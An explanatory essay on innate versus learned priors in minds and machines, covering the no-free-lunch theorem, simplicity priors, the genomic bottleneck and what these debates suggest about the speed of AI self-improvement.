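# Learned and innate priors in general intelligence, and what they imply for the speed of AI self-improvement

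## What the dispute is about

Nativism and empiricism are rival accounts of how minds get their abilities. Nativists hold that people and other animals are born with a good deal of specialised mental structure, which evolved by natural selection. Empiricists hold that people and other animals start with a few general means of learning and build the specialised structure from experience. Philosophers have argued about this since Plato and Aristotle, and psychologists and linguists revived the argument in the second half of the twentieth century. It now matters to AI researchers too, because a machine's abilities must also be built in, learned or both. AI companies plan to have AI systems take over the research that improves AI systems, and how fast those systems could improve may depend on what makes a mind general.

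A foal walks within hours of birth, while a human child needs about a year. The foal has had almost no time to learn, so most of the skill must be built into its nervous system. Margolis and Laurence's *In Defense of Nativism* gives a clearer example. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels alone, with no solid objects to handle. When he later gave them nuts, they went through the whole routine of digging, covering and patting, even on a hard floor with no earth to dig.

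It is harder to say what the child was born with. It walks late, but it goes on to skate, read and do sums. Cain's survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, includes arguments for both sides. Spiders do not learn to spin webs, and it would be odd if the human brain alone lacked evolved, specialised parts. Yet humans stay helpless far longer than other apes, and a common explanation is that a long childhood gives them time to learn, which would be of little benefit if their knowledge were innate.

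### The terms

A *prior* is what a learner assumes, before seeing a task's data, about which answers are likely. When an adult points at a zebra and says "zebra", a small child takes the word to name the animal, though this single example would fit the stripes or the field behind it equally well. The child relies on a prior to choose the right meaning.

An *innate* feature comes from the genome, or in a machine from its designers, rather than from the learner's own experience. A prior can be innate or learned. The child's assumption about "zebra", for example, could come from two years of watching things move about. A reader's comment on *5 myths about learning and innateness* (2022), by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and self-declared nativist, gives an example of an innate feature in a machine. Designers decide whether a language model takes in text in both directions, as Google's BERT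 does, or in one direction only, as the GPT models do, and training then works within that choice.

The *learning algorithm* is the procedure that turns experience into changed behaviour, as distinct from the knowledge it produces. Marcus points out that at least one such procedure has to be innate, since a learner that first had to learn how to learn could never begin.

*Sample efficiency* is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) between birth and adulthood. He estimates that the leading AI models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the gap close to a millionfold. The low end of his range gives a gap of about 50,000-fold.

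Such ratios depend on when the counting starts, and a language model learns in several ways. *Pretraining* is the first and largest stage. Developers run the model over a vast body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the next token well. *In-context learning* happens afterwards, within a single prompt, when the model adapts to instructions or examples while its parameters stay fixed. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes the better kinds of attempt more likely. Patel notes that a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a common form of reinforcement learning has the model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times.

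In-context learning can be very quick by comparison. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, a leading model can read the documentation of an unfamiliar programming interface once and then use it correctly. The same system therefore looks very slow or very fast at learning depending on the prior knowledge it has when measurement begins, so a figure for sample efficiency means little without a description of that prior.

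### Two meanings of general intelligence

People use "general intelligence" to mean both competence at many tasks and the ability to acquire new skills quickly. The two are so closely linked in humans that we rarely need separate words for them, but a machine can have one without the other.

Patel, who takes sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence, says AI companies widen the range of what their models can do by having hundreds of human experts write sample solutions and grading rubrics for each skill. He imagines a person with a strange learning disability who had to read every public repository on GitHub, the code-sharing site, before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would think it sensible to train such a person, but training a model this way is worthwhile because what it learns once is used in billions of sessions. A company can therefore greatly widen a model's range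 of skills while making little progress on its sample efficiency.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposes something close to a test of the second kind in a comment under *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. He imagines giving a generic learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, then 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. He argues that no algorithm known today would then drive like a human, because otherwise somebody would already have built self-driving cars that way. The post's author concedes in reply that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, but doubts that they will look very exotic.

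Nativists and empiricists disagree mostly about this second meaning. With enough data, learners with quite different starting points may all become competent, so competence after little data is what needs explaining. The best-known nativist argument, the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, starts there. Nativists argue that a learner acquires some ability, that its experience contained too little information for a general-purpose learning system to acquire it, and that the learner must therefore have started with more than such a system.

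Margolis and Laurence give the example that some English-speaking children go through a stage of asking questions like "What do you think what Cookie Monster eats?" The adults around them don't talk like that. But the children put the extra word only in certain positions, and German, which they have never heard, allows the same pattern. Critics answer that nativists underrate how much a general statistical learner could learn from ordinary speech.

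The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument applies poorly to machines, even if it holds for children. Long (2024), in *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence*, objects that AI systems often have access to far more data than any human, so the stimulus is not poor. He concludes that built-in specialised knowledge is clearly not the only possible route to human-level AI. His conclusion does not settle how well a machine that reached human level by learning from abundant data would handle a subject where data are scarce.

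### Why "both matter" does not settle it

Everyone in the debate agrees that nature and nurture both matter, so saying this does not settle the dispute. Margolis and Laurence observe that people learn from what happens to them and rocks do not, so something in people has to account for the difference. Empiricists as well as nativists usually take it to be innate. Margolis and Laurence cite the philosopher W. V. Quine's remark that even the behaviourist is "cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms".

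Nativists accept that learning occurs. Marcus gives the example of learned taste aversion, in which an animal that falls ill soon after tasting something avoids that taste for a very long time. The animal learns to do this through an innate mechanism that handles one narrow kind of information.

Nativists and empiricists disagree about what kind of features a system starts with. Long defines a nativist system as one whose initial state has domain-specific features, and an empiricist system as one whose initial state has only domain-general ones. A domain-specific feature applies to one subject matter, such as faces or grammar, while a domain-general one applies to any. Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, define domain generality strictly. A domain-general mechanism must have no built-in content, and it must not construct some contents more readily than others.

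The word "initial" matters because empiricists can accept that an adult mind contains specialised systems for language or faces, provided that general systems built them through learning. Finding a specialised region in an adult brain therefore does not settle the dispute by itself. Margolis and Laurence describe nativism and empiricism as the two poles of a continuum, and a theorist may lean towards one on language and the other on the rest of mental life.

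Marcus, by contrast, counts as a nativist anyone who believes that some nontrivial part of the mind is innate, even if that part is entirely domain-general. Almost everyone is a nativist by this standard, which is the conclusion he wants, but the word no longer distinguishes the sides in the dispute. Long's definition keeps that distinction and matches common usage. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, likewise says that contemporary nativism is mostly about domain-specific learning mechanisms.

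Marcus still has a point that Long's definition can obscure. How much is innate is a separate question from how specialised it is. A brain might start out with a large and intricate learning apparatus that contains nothing about faces or grammar. Long's definition would class it as empiricist, along with a learning algorithm short enough to print on a page, although building or improving the two would be very different tasks.

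### Four positions

Of the views in this dispute, *evolved modularity* attributes the most built-in structure to the mind. Cosmides and Tooby describe the mind as a collection of circuits that natural selection designed for problems our hunter-gatherer ancestors met repeatedly, such as recognising faces, reading threats and finding the way. On this view, mathematics and driving are by-products of those circuits. Cain notes that it is hard to see how modules that evolved on the African savannah would equip humans to live successfully in the Arctic and in industrial cities, as they do. Particular modules can also look speculative. Cosmides and Tooby proposed one for detecting cheats, but critics doubt that small, tightly knit bands of hunter-gatherers offered much opportunity to cheat.

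The *core knowledge* view holds that the mind has a small number of systems with innate content. Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core Knowledge*, propose four such systems, rejecting both a single general-purpose learning system and a myriad of special-purpose ones. Spelke (2023), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, raises the number to six.

The evidence comes largely from infants. Cain describes a classic 1985 experiment in which four-month-olds watched a screen swing through a half circle until they grew bored. The experimenters then placed a block in its path. Sometimes the screen stopped at the hidden block, and sometimes it swung all the way round because the experimenters had secretly removed the block. The infants looked longer when the screen swung all the way round, as if they had expected the block to go on existing out of sight. Four months is early for a child to have learned that,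 but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

According to the *universal learner* hypothesis, the genome specifies much less of the mind. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell (2015) proposes that only the machinery of learning and reward, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits are innate, and that the mind learns everything else it can do. A commenter on the essay objected that brain regions specialise in much the same way from person to person, and that the young of various mammals show complex behaviour at birth. Cannell concedes that one could build any amount of innate function into the initial architecture, but claims that, measured in bits, it is very small compared with what the brain later learns. How much wiring a genome can specify is partly an empirical question.

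The fourth position grew out of work on machines and concerns when a learner acquires its prior. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, fast learning depends largely on the representations a learner starts with, and less on the algorithm it then runs. Pretraining can supply such representations. On this account, a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours is building on nearly two decades of earlier training. The position is compatible with the others, since evolution may have supplied part of what the teenager starts with, and the post includes evolved priors among its explanations.

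| Position | Holder | Where fast, general learning comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved modularity | Cosmides and Tooby | Many specialised circuits, each shaped by natural selection for a recurring ancestral problem. |
| Core knowledge | Spelke and Kinzler | A few innate systems, for such things as objects, agents and number, on which later learning builds. |
| Universal learner | Cannell | A general learning system that acquires nearly all its specialised skills during life. |
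| Priors learned by pretraining | *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* | Rich representations from earlier, broad experience, which make each new task cheap to learn. |

### Why the answer might bear on speed

*Self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research or training that makes AI systems more capable. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last months or less, and a slow one would last years or decades.

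The AI companies' plan, as Patel describes it, is to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. How long that takes depends in part on where generality comes from. If it comes from a compact learning algorithm, one discovery could speed up learning in every subject at once, and the researchers might be able to test it in small training runs. If it comes from a great many specialised mechanisms, the researchers have to discover and test each one separately. If it comes from priors that training extracts from data, they have to improve the data, and a proper test may mean collecting more and training a large model again. Automated researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish even if they thought a hundred times faster than people.

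Facts about human brains bear only indirectly on the speed of AI self-improvement. Long distinguishes whether nativism is the only possible route to human-level AI from whether it is the most practical one, and speed depends on the second question. Engineers can write specialised knowledge into a system directly or let the system learn or evolve it. Each approach has advantages, but Long judges that the past decade favours learning. This fits what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson", that methods relying on large amounts of data and computation keep beating methods that rely on hand-coded knowledge. So even if the human brain turned out to be full of evolved modules, AI builders might not have to reproduce them one by one.

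Progress can also be slowed and still accelerate. AI systems that surpass people can no longer draw on human examples at their own level, so one might expect progress to stall. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that this loss makes every later step harder by roughly the same amount. If each step would have been shorter than the one before, and all of them now take 50 per cent longer, the steps still get shorter. That reasoning holds only as long as the handicap does not grow from one step to the next.

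## Why every learner needs a prior, and whether it must be a specialised one

The argument from the poverty of the stimulus depends on facts about what children hear. Another argument for built-in structure starts from a mathematical proof, published by computer scientists in the 1990s, that no learner can generalise well without assumptions. Since people generalise well in many subjects, one might conclude that evolution gave them specialised assumptions for each. The AI researcher François Chollet also uses the same proof in his case against an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would improve themselves at a runaway pace.

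A learner's assumptions need not be explicit. An *inductive bias* is any feature of a learner that makes it prefer some generalisations over others, and it amounts to a prior built into a real system. According to *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined such biases in 1980 and proved that a learner without any can do no better than memorise its examples.

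### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, gave the best-known version of the result. A *target function* is the true rule that assigns a label to each input, and the learner has to estimate it from examples. Suppose there are finitely many inputs, two possible labels and no noise, and count only mistakes on inputs the learner has not seen. If N is the number of possible target functions, and err(A, f) is the share of unseen inputs that learner A mislabels when f is the truth, then for every learner A

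(1/N) × Σ err(A, f) = 1/2,

where the sum runs over all N target functions. Averaged this way, every learner does as well as a coin toss.

An example with three kinds of mushroom shows why every learner needs a prior. Each kind is either edible (E) or poisonous (P), so there are eight possible target functions. A forager learns whether kinds 1 and 2 are edible and has to guess about kind 3. The table compares three rules for guessing.

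| True labels of mushrooms 1, 2, 3 | Same as mushroom 2 | Opposite of mushroom 2 | Always "edible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, E, E | right | wrong | right |
| E, E, P | wrong | right | wrong |
| E, P, E | wrong | right | right |
| E, P, P | right | wrong | wrong |
| P, E, E | right | wrong | right |
| P, E, P | wrong | right | wrong |
| P, P, E | wrong | right | right |
| P, P, P | right | wrong | wrong |

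Each rule is right four times out of eight, and no rule could do better. Whatever the forager has learned about the first two mushrooms, two target functions remain. They disagree about the third mushroom, so any guess is right for exactly one of them.

The theorem applies even to cross-validation, which researchers often use to choose between learning algorithms. They hold back part of the data, train each algorithm on the rest, and keep the one that does best on the part they held back. Wolpert compared this with keeping the one that does worst, and over all possible target functions, each method beats the other equally often. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) admits that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would choose the second method. He infers that scientists share a prior about the world which almost nobody disputes and which is very hard to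 express mathematically.

The conclusion that all learners are equal depends on giving every target function equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under that assumption, however many mushrooms the forager has tried, the next one is still as likely to be poisonous as edible, so no learner can predict it better than another.

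Wolpert replies that he never meant the uniform average to describe the world. An algorithm does well when it suits the distribution of problems it meets, and an uneven distribution need not favour the algorithm one prefers. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has given no good reason to assume any distribution over possible worlds, let alone a uniform one. They defend a weaker statement that needs no average: every fixed rule that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another rule does well.

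The weaker statement is enough to show that every learner needs an inductive bias. The blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) gives much the same summary of the original theorem, that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions. The remaining questions are how much the right assumptions help and how specific they have to be.

### What a good prior saves

Bayesian prediction lets us measure the value of a prior. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each with a weight, and the weights add up to one. It predicts by taking the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. After each observation, it raises the weights of the hypotheses that gave the observation a high probability and lowers the others.

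*Log loss* measures how bad a prediction was by the probability p it gave to what happened. The loss is −log2 p bits, so it is zero if the learner gave the outcome a probability of 1, one bit if it gave 1/2, and ten bits if it gave 1/1,024. Over a series of observations, the losses add up to −log2 of the probability the learner gave to the whole series.

Let w be the weight that the prior gave to the true hypothesis, and T the probability that the true hypothesis gives to the whole series. The learner's own probability for the series is a weighted sum over all its hypotheses, and w × T is one term in that sum. None of the other terms is negative, so the sum is at least w × T. Taking −log2 of both sides gives

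learner's total loss ≤ −log2 T − log2 w.

The term −log2 T is the loss of a forecaster who knew the truth from the start. The learner's total loss therefore exceeds that forecaster's by at most −log2 w bits, however long the series runs.

If the prior gives the truth a weight of 2^−10, the learner loses at most 10 extra bits. With a weight of 2^−1000, it loses at most 1,000. For example, a learner choosing among 1,024 equally likely hypotheses needs ten yes-or-no observations to find the truth if each one rules out half of the hypotheses that remain. If it starts with 2^1000 hypotheses, it needs a thousand. A thousand bits hardly matter for a system that trains on trillions of words, but the difference is decisive for an animal that has to decide whether a kind of mushroom is safe after trying two.

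Because a prior's weights add up to one, a learner can give more weight to some hypotheses only by giving less to others. If it gives the true hypothesis no weight, no amount of evidence can change that. A narrow prior therefore helps on the problems it is specialised for, but can be disastrous on others.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that includes every hypothesis a computer could represent. It rests on what is now called *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. Solomonoff's universal prior gives a hypothesis of complexity K a weight of roughly 2^−K. By the bound above, a learner with this prior needs at most about K extra bits to learn any pattern that a K-bit program can describe, whether the pattern concerns planets or grammar. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, because a fixed-length translator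 lets a program in one language run in another.

Nobody can run this learner, because no procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. If a program outputs the data, the data's complexity is at most that program's length. But proving that no shorter program exists would require knowing what every shorter program outputs, and some of them run forever, with no general way to tell which. The universal prior is therefore an ideal for real learners to approximate.

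### Does the prior have to be specialised?

Solomonoff's prior makes it hard to argue from "every learner needs a prior" to "every good learner needs specialised priors". It favours some hypotheses very strongly, as any prior must, but only because they are short, and it applies to any subject matter.

A preference for short programs is not domain-general by Cosmides and Tooby's strict definition, because it favours some contents over others. Every other bias does too, and the theorem shows that a learner needs some bias. Their definition therefore implies that no learner that generalises successfully is domain-general, which settles the dispute against empiricists without any evidence from children or brains. By Long's looser standard, a preference for simplicity is domain-general, and the theorem leaves the dispute open.

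The theorem also doesn't specify where a prior comes from. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard learning algorithms take two inputs, the data and a *model*, meaning a set of candidate hypotheses that someone has chosen for the problem. The algorithm is generic, and the model supplies the bias. In a person, the bias might come from the genome or from earlier learning, and either would satisfy the theorem. Some prior must still be present at the start, as Marcus insists, but it could be quite general.

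A general learner can even pick out a specialised prior by itself. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, consider someone who tries 100 million different models on the same problem and keeps the one that does best on 20,000 held-back examples. They calculate that, with more than 99 per cent probability, its error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-back examples, so its success is unlikely to be mere luck. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. As they acknowledge, training so many models would take an enormous amount of computation, so this method saves data but not computation.

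### Simplicity as a broad prior

A preference for simplicity can work across many subjects only if the data in those subjects have simple structure. Goldblum and colleagues argue that they do. Nearly all possible strings of data are incompressible, since at most one string of bits in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. A uniform average over all possible data is therefore an average over noise. By contrast, when Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real image and tabular datasets, the labels shrank far below the size that random labels would need.

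Networks also have a preference that suits such data. The team took tables on subjects such as advertisement clicks and airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel for each column, and trained convolutional networks on the images. These networks have a built-in prior for pictures, in which neighbouring pixels are related, but the position of a column in these tables means nothing. The networks still predicted well. A mathematical guarantee based only on how far each trained network could be compressed nearly accounted for their accuracy, which suggests that a general preference for simple rules explains most of it.

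The same paper tested language models on number sequences. Some sequences have short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i for 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on, while others need longer ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 gave sequences exponentially lower probability as their shortest formulas grew longer. GPT-3 could have learned this preference for simplicity from its training text, so the team also had GPT-2, an earlier model, generate strings of ten binary symbols with random parameters and no training. Repetitive strings such as 0101010101 came up exponentially more often than complicated ones, and training made the tendency stronger.

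That preference is innate in the sense used for machines, because it came from the designers' choice of architecture and starting values. It is also very modest, because the experiment on untrained networks shows only a tendency towards repetition, which is much less than a tendency to find the simple law behind messy observations. The tables are better evidence for a broad prior, because they come from real problems that the designers of image networks never had in mind.

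Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, turns the idea into a practical method. Engineers used to prevent wild generalisations by restricting what a model could fit, for example to straight lines or gentle curves. Wilson instead recommends a *soft* inductive bias, which allows every option but penalises complicated ones. His example is a polynomial with powers of x up to the fifteenth and a penalty that grows with each power. The model fits a line when the data lie on one, because the penalty discourages higher powers, but it can still fit a more complicated curve when the evidence for it outweighs the penalty. In his tests, this model did as well as or better than both a rigid polynomial and an unrestricted one, on small and large datasets.

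Wolpert would say that none of this refutes the theorem. In his 2020 chapter, he objects that people who try to refute it by appealing to simplicity just assume a prior under which simple rules are likely. He is right that nobody can prove in advance that the world is simple. But whether generality needs specialised priors is a question about learners in this world, so evidence can answer it without such a proof. If real problems in many subjects share enough structure, one broad prior can work for all of them.

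### What limited data and computing power change

The nativist argument does better when data are scarce. A version of Wilson's bound shows by how much. Let P be the weight that the prior gave to the hypothesis a learner ends up with, n the number of examples, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. Then

true error ≤ error on the examples + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Suppose we want 95 per cent confidence that the true error is at most five percentage points above the error on the examples. If the prior gave the hypothesis a weight of 2^−10, about 2,000 examples are enough, but if it gave 2^−1000, the guarantee requires about 139,000. Learners often need fewer examples than such guarantees require, but a prior that already favours the right answer still greatly reduces the number needed, and a child who learns "zebra" from a single example must have such a prior.

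Computing power is limited too. A Bayesian learner with 2^1000 hypotheses needs a reasonable amount of data, but no computer could update the probability of each one individually. Practical networks search only a small part of the space, so they miss many simple answers. Goldblum and colleagues concede that transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, do a bounded amount of computation on each input, so they cannot run many short algorithms that would generalise well. A specialised mechanism can avoid most of the search.

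Desert ants illustrate the benefits of specialisation. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes how the ants track the distance and direction they have walked and compute a path home across ground without landmarks. An ant has neither the time nor the brain to discover this method by trial and error. The method would work badly in a forest, where obstacles break up the route and landmarks are a better guide.

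So a nativist can say that specific priors are valuable wherever experience or computation is scarce, as it was for most of our ancestors. But a long childhood could also supply those priors in people, so their value doesn't show that evolution did. Soft biases also make the distinction between innate and learned priors less sharp. Wilson reports that models with only a mild preference for rotational symmetry often did as well on molecules, where the symmetry is exact, as models with the symmetry built in. Where the symmetry was only approximate, the models with the mild preference did much better. Evolution could likewise have given infants a mild preference for certain patterns, with the rest learned from experience.

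### General, universal or specialised

Two prominent AI researchers debated much the same question in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory.

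Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns to solve. But he said that the brain approximates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, and that such an architecture could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

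Two months later, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, set out his side of the argument at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They reply that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, with finite time and memory it can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. They are right, and Hassabis's argument from Turing machines is weak for a related reason. The dispute about priors concerns whether a learner can find the right rule after a few examples, and being able to represent any rule doesn't guarantee that.

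Their own use of the theorem is also doubtful. They restate it as the claim that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This differs from Wolpert's argument and assumes that each task needs its own share of energy. If tasks have structure in common, as Goldblum's tables suggest, work on one also contributes to another. The chess example is weak evidence too. A dedicated program beats Magnus Carlsen but cannot learn to drive, and Hassabis never claimed that people are the best at everything.

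The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Both accept that finite systems must favour some problems over others. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI research to aim at adaptability, measured by how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range it can learn. They say this requires strong assumptions about the world, which they propose machines acquire through self-supervised learning, where a model learns from raw data by predicting some parts of it from others. Their case for specialisation is therefore quite compatible with priors that come from general learning.

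In November 2025, Oldenburg and colleagues offered an explanation of why such arguments last so long. They distinguish *realists*, who think intelligence is a single capacity that different systems have in different degrees, from *pluralists*, who think it is a collection of separate abilities that no common scale can measure. Many researchers hold one of these views without saying so, and it affects how they interpret evidence. Scaling laws, for example, are the regular improvements in performance that come with larger models and more training data. A realist sees these improvements as progress towards general intelligence, while a pluralist sees models getting better at the particular tests people chose.

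For the realist reading, they cite a 2023 paper that described GPT-4 as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, and for the pluralist reading, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who borrowed an old joke that the first monkey to climb a tree was not making progress towards the moon. The pairing is less telling than it looks because Mitchell was writing in 2021, two years before GPT-4 came out, so the two works could not be interpretations of the same results.

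Experiments can also test some of the disagreement. Training on one subject should reduce the number of examples needed in an unrelated one if there is a common capacity, or at least a common structure in the world for a learner to exploit, but should help little if abilities are separate. Researchers can measure this far more easily in machines than in children, because they control everything the machine has seen.

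## What a genome can specify and what a brain must learn

Every learner needs a prior, but the theory doesn't settle whether people inherit their priors or learn them. What evolution contributes must pass from parent to child, mostly through the genome, which can hold only a limited amount of information. Both sides of the dispute use this limit as evidence.

### The genomic bottleneck

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) compares this capacity with about an hour of streaming video.

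The brain has about 100 billion neurons and some 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. A complete list of the wiring would have to name the target neuron of every synapse. Picking one neuron out of 100 billion takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits, so the list would need

10^14 synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits.

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls the mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*.

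*Lost in translation* cites an estimate of only one bit per synapse, which would still make the list more than 16,000 times too long for the genome. A larger genome would not help much either. Zador mentions a lungfish genome over 40 times the size of ours, which would still be about 15,000 times too small for his list.

The genome of a very small animal is large enough to specify all of its neural wiring. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate that a table of all its possible connections takes about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold 200 million. Within an inbred strain, the wiring is in fact largely the same from worm to worm.

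So the human genome cannot list the brain's connections one by one. *Lost in translation* concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture must differ from person to person. This follows only if the wiring has no description much shorter than the list. *Constructive connectomics* objects that counting connections this way assumes any wiring diagram is possible, when real wiring has many regularities. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. The length of the list is only an upper bound on the wiring's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of its shortest description.

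*Constructive connectomics* also proposes how an embryo might wire a brain from a short genetic code. Dividing cells form a family tree, and differences in gene activity between its branches create gradients across the growing brain. Nerve fibres can then follow these gradients to distant targets, so the genome does not have to store a separate route for each fibre.

Zador's other example of a short rule is to find the network that plays Go best, given the rules of the game. This takes one line to state, but the network is very complicated and finding it takes an enormous amount of computation. A genome could likewise specify a way of learning and leave the details to experience. It could also specify rules that build a specialised circuit before birth. The bottleneck is compatible with both, so it does not settle the dispute between nativists and empiricists. It does imply that if the adult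 brain contains more than six billion bits of detail that no rule can compress, the excess must come from experience or chance.

### Why evolution would build in behaviour

Zador argues that a great deal of animal behaviour is innate in spite of the bottleneck, because many animals become competent too quickly for learning of any kind to explain it. Spiders, for example, are ready to hunt at birth. Children also need far fewer labelled examples than some AI systems. One system for answering questions about images was trained on more than ten million, and a child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to collect as many. Many AI researchers have supposed that children have some powerful way of learning from unlabelled experience, but Zador argues from the speed of other animals that this cannot be the whole explanation.

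Natural selection should favour such early competence. Zador compares a species born with 98 per cent of its adult ability to one born with 50 per cent, which needs a month to learn the rest. If the adults are equally capable, the species with more innate ability outcompetes the other, because more of its young survive and breed sooner. Learning is worth the delay only if it makes the adults more capable, as it can when conditions change within a lifetime. An animal that eats fruit might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local trees grow.

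Zador describes evolution as an *outer loop* that shapes learners over many generations, and an animal's own learning as an *inner loop* within one lifetime. A neural network that starts from random weights has to get from its training what an animal gets from both loops, so Zador thinks it is misleading to compare that training with a child's learning alone.

Zador's argument applies less well to people. He calls humans an outlier because we take so long to mature, and his best evidence comes from animals with much narrower abilities than ours. Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues also acknowledge that their simple model of selection for early competence does not explain why mammals stay helpless for so long.

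### A small code for a large network

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a short code could encode a real skill. They used a small artificial neural network, the "genomic" network, to generate the connection strengths, or weights, of a much larger network that performed a task. Each neuron in the large network had a binary label. The genomic network took the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons produced all of the large network's weights.

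The team briefly trained the large network on its task, trained the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights, and then rebuilt the large network from the genomic one. For handwritten digit recognition, they repeated this cycle 500 times. They then measured how well the rebuilt network performed before any further training.

| Task | Weights in the large network compared with the genomic one | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy of an ordinary, fully trained network |
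|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times as many | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times as many | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92 times as many | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent on either task. Shuffling the generated weights for the digit task reduced accuracy before training to that level, so the skill depended on the particular pattern of connections, not just on the sizes of the weights. On a simple video game, the network still played almost perfectly from the start after 3,500-fold compression.

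The experiment supports the claim that a small genome could hold specialised abilities. The code that gave 94 per cent accuracy on digits had 1,973 parameters, or less than eight kilobytes at four bytes each. One per cent of the human genome's capacity could hold over 900 such codes. The comparison is loose because genes do not store network weights, but it shows that the bottleneck alone is a poor argument against the mind having many evolved modules.

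The experiment does not establish whether evolution could find such codes, because what the large network learned fed back into the code, as if parents could pass on skills they had acquired. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic, but they argue that ordinary natural selection can have a similar effect.

On the photographs, the network began far ahead but then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same accuracy. The codes had mixed effects on new tasks. A code for digits slightly slowed learning to classify clothing, as though the network first had to unlearn the digits, but the code for photographs reduced the training needed to recognise house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the weights worked equally well but required 92 times as many parameters as the code.

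Zador suspects that a small genome is an advantage because it favours wiring rules general enough to work on many problems. The results partly support this. Codes for the early layers of the photograph network helped with house numbers more than direct copies of those layers did, but codes for its last layers slowed learning. An innate skill therefore speeds up later learning when the new task is similar enough to the old one, and can slow it otherwise.

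### Five things a genome could set

A genome could shape a mind by setting its layout, its learning rules, its rewards, what it attends to, or what it knows.

Layout means where cells go and which regions connect to each other. Zador's example is the retina, whose wiring follows rules that do not depend on experience.

Learning rules determine how and when connections change. Some are useful for almost any input, while others are very narrow. Steven Byrnes, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, cites a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it wins. The mouse's experience changes its behaviour, but evolution fixed what this circuit can learn.

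Rewards and *loss functions*, which measure how badly a learner is doing, determine what it learns to do. Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* gives the example of taste. Infants are born with basic taste detectors and simple likes and dislikes. Feedback from digestion and general health then refines these, so some adults come to enjoy coffee and beer. Byrnes imagines a bird that is born able to judge a good song but not to sing one, and that practises until its song meets the standard. Every bird of the species might end up with much the same song, so a universal behaviour that looks innate can still be learned.

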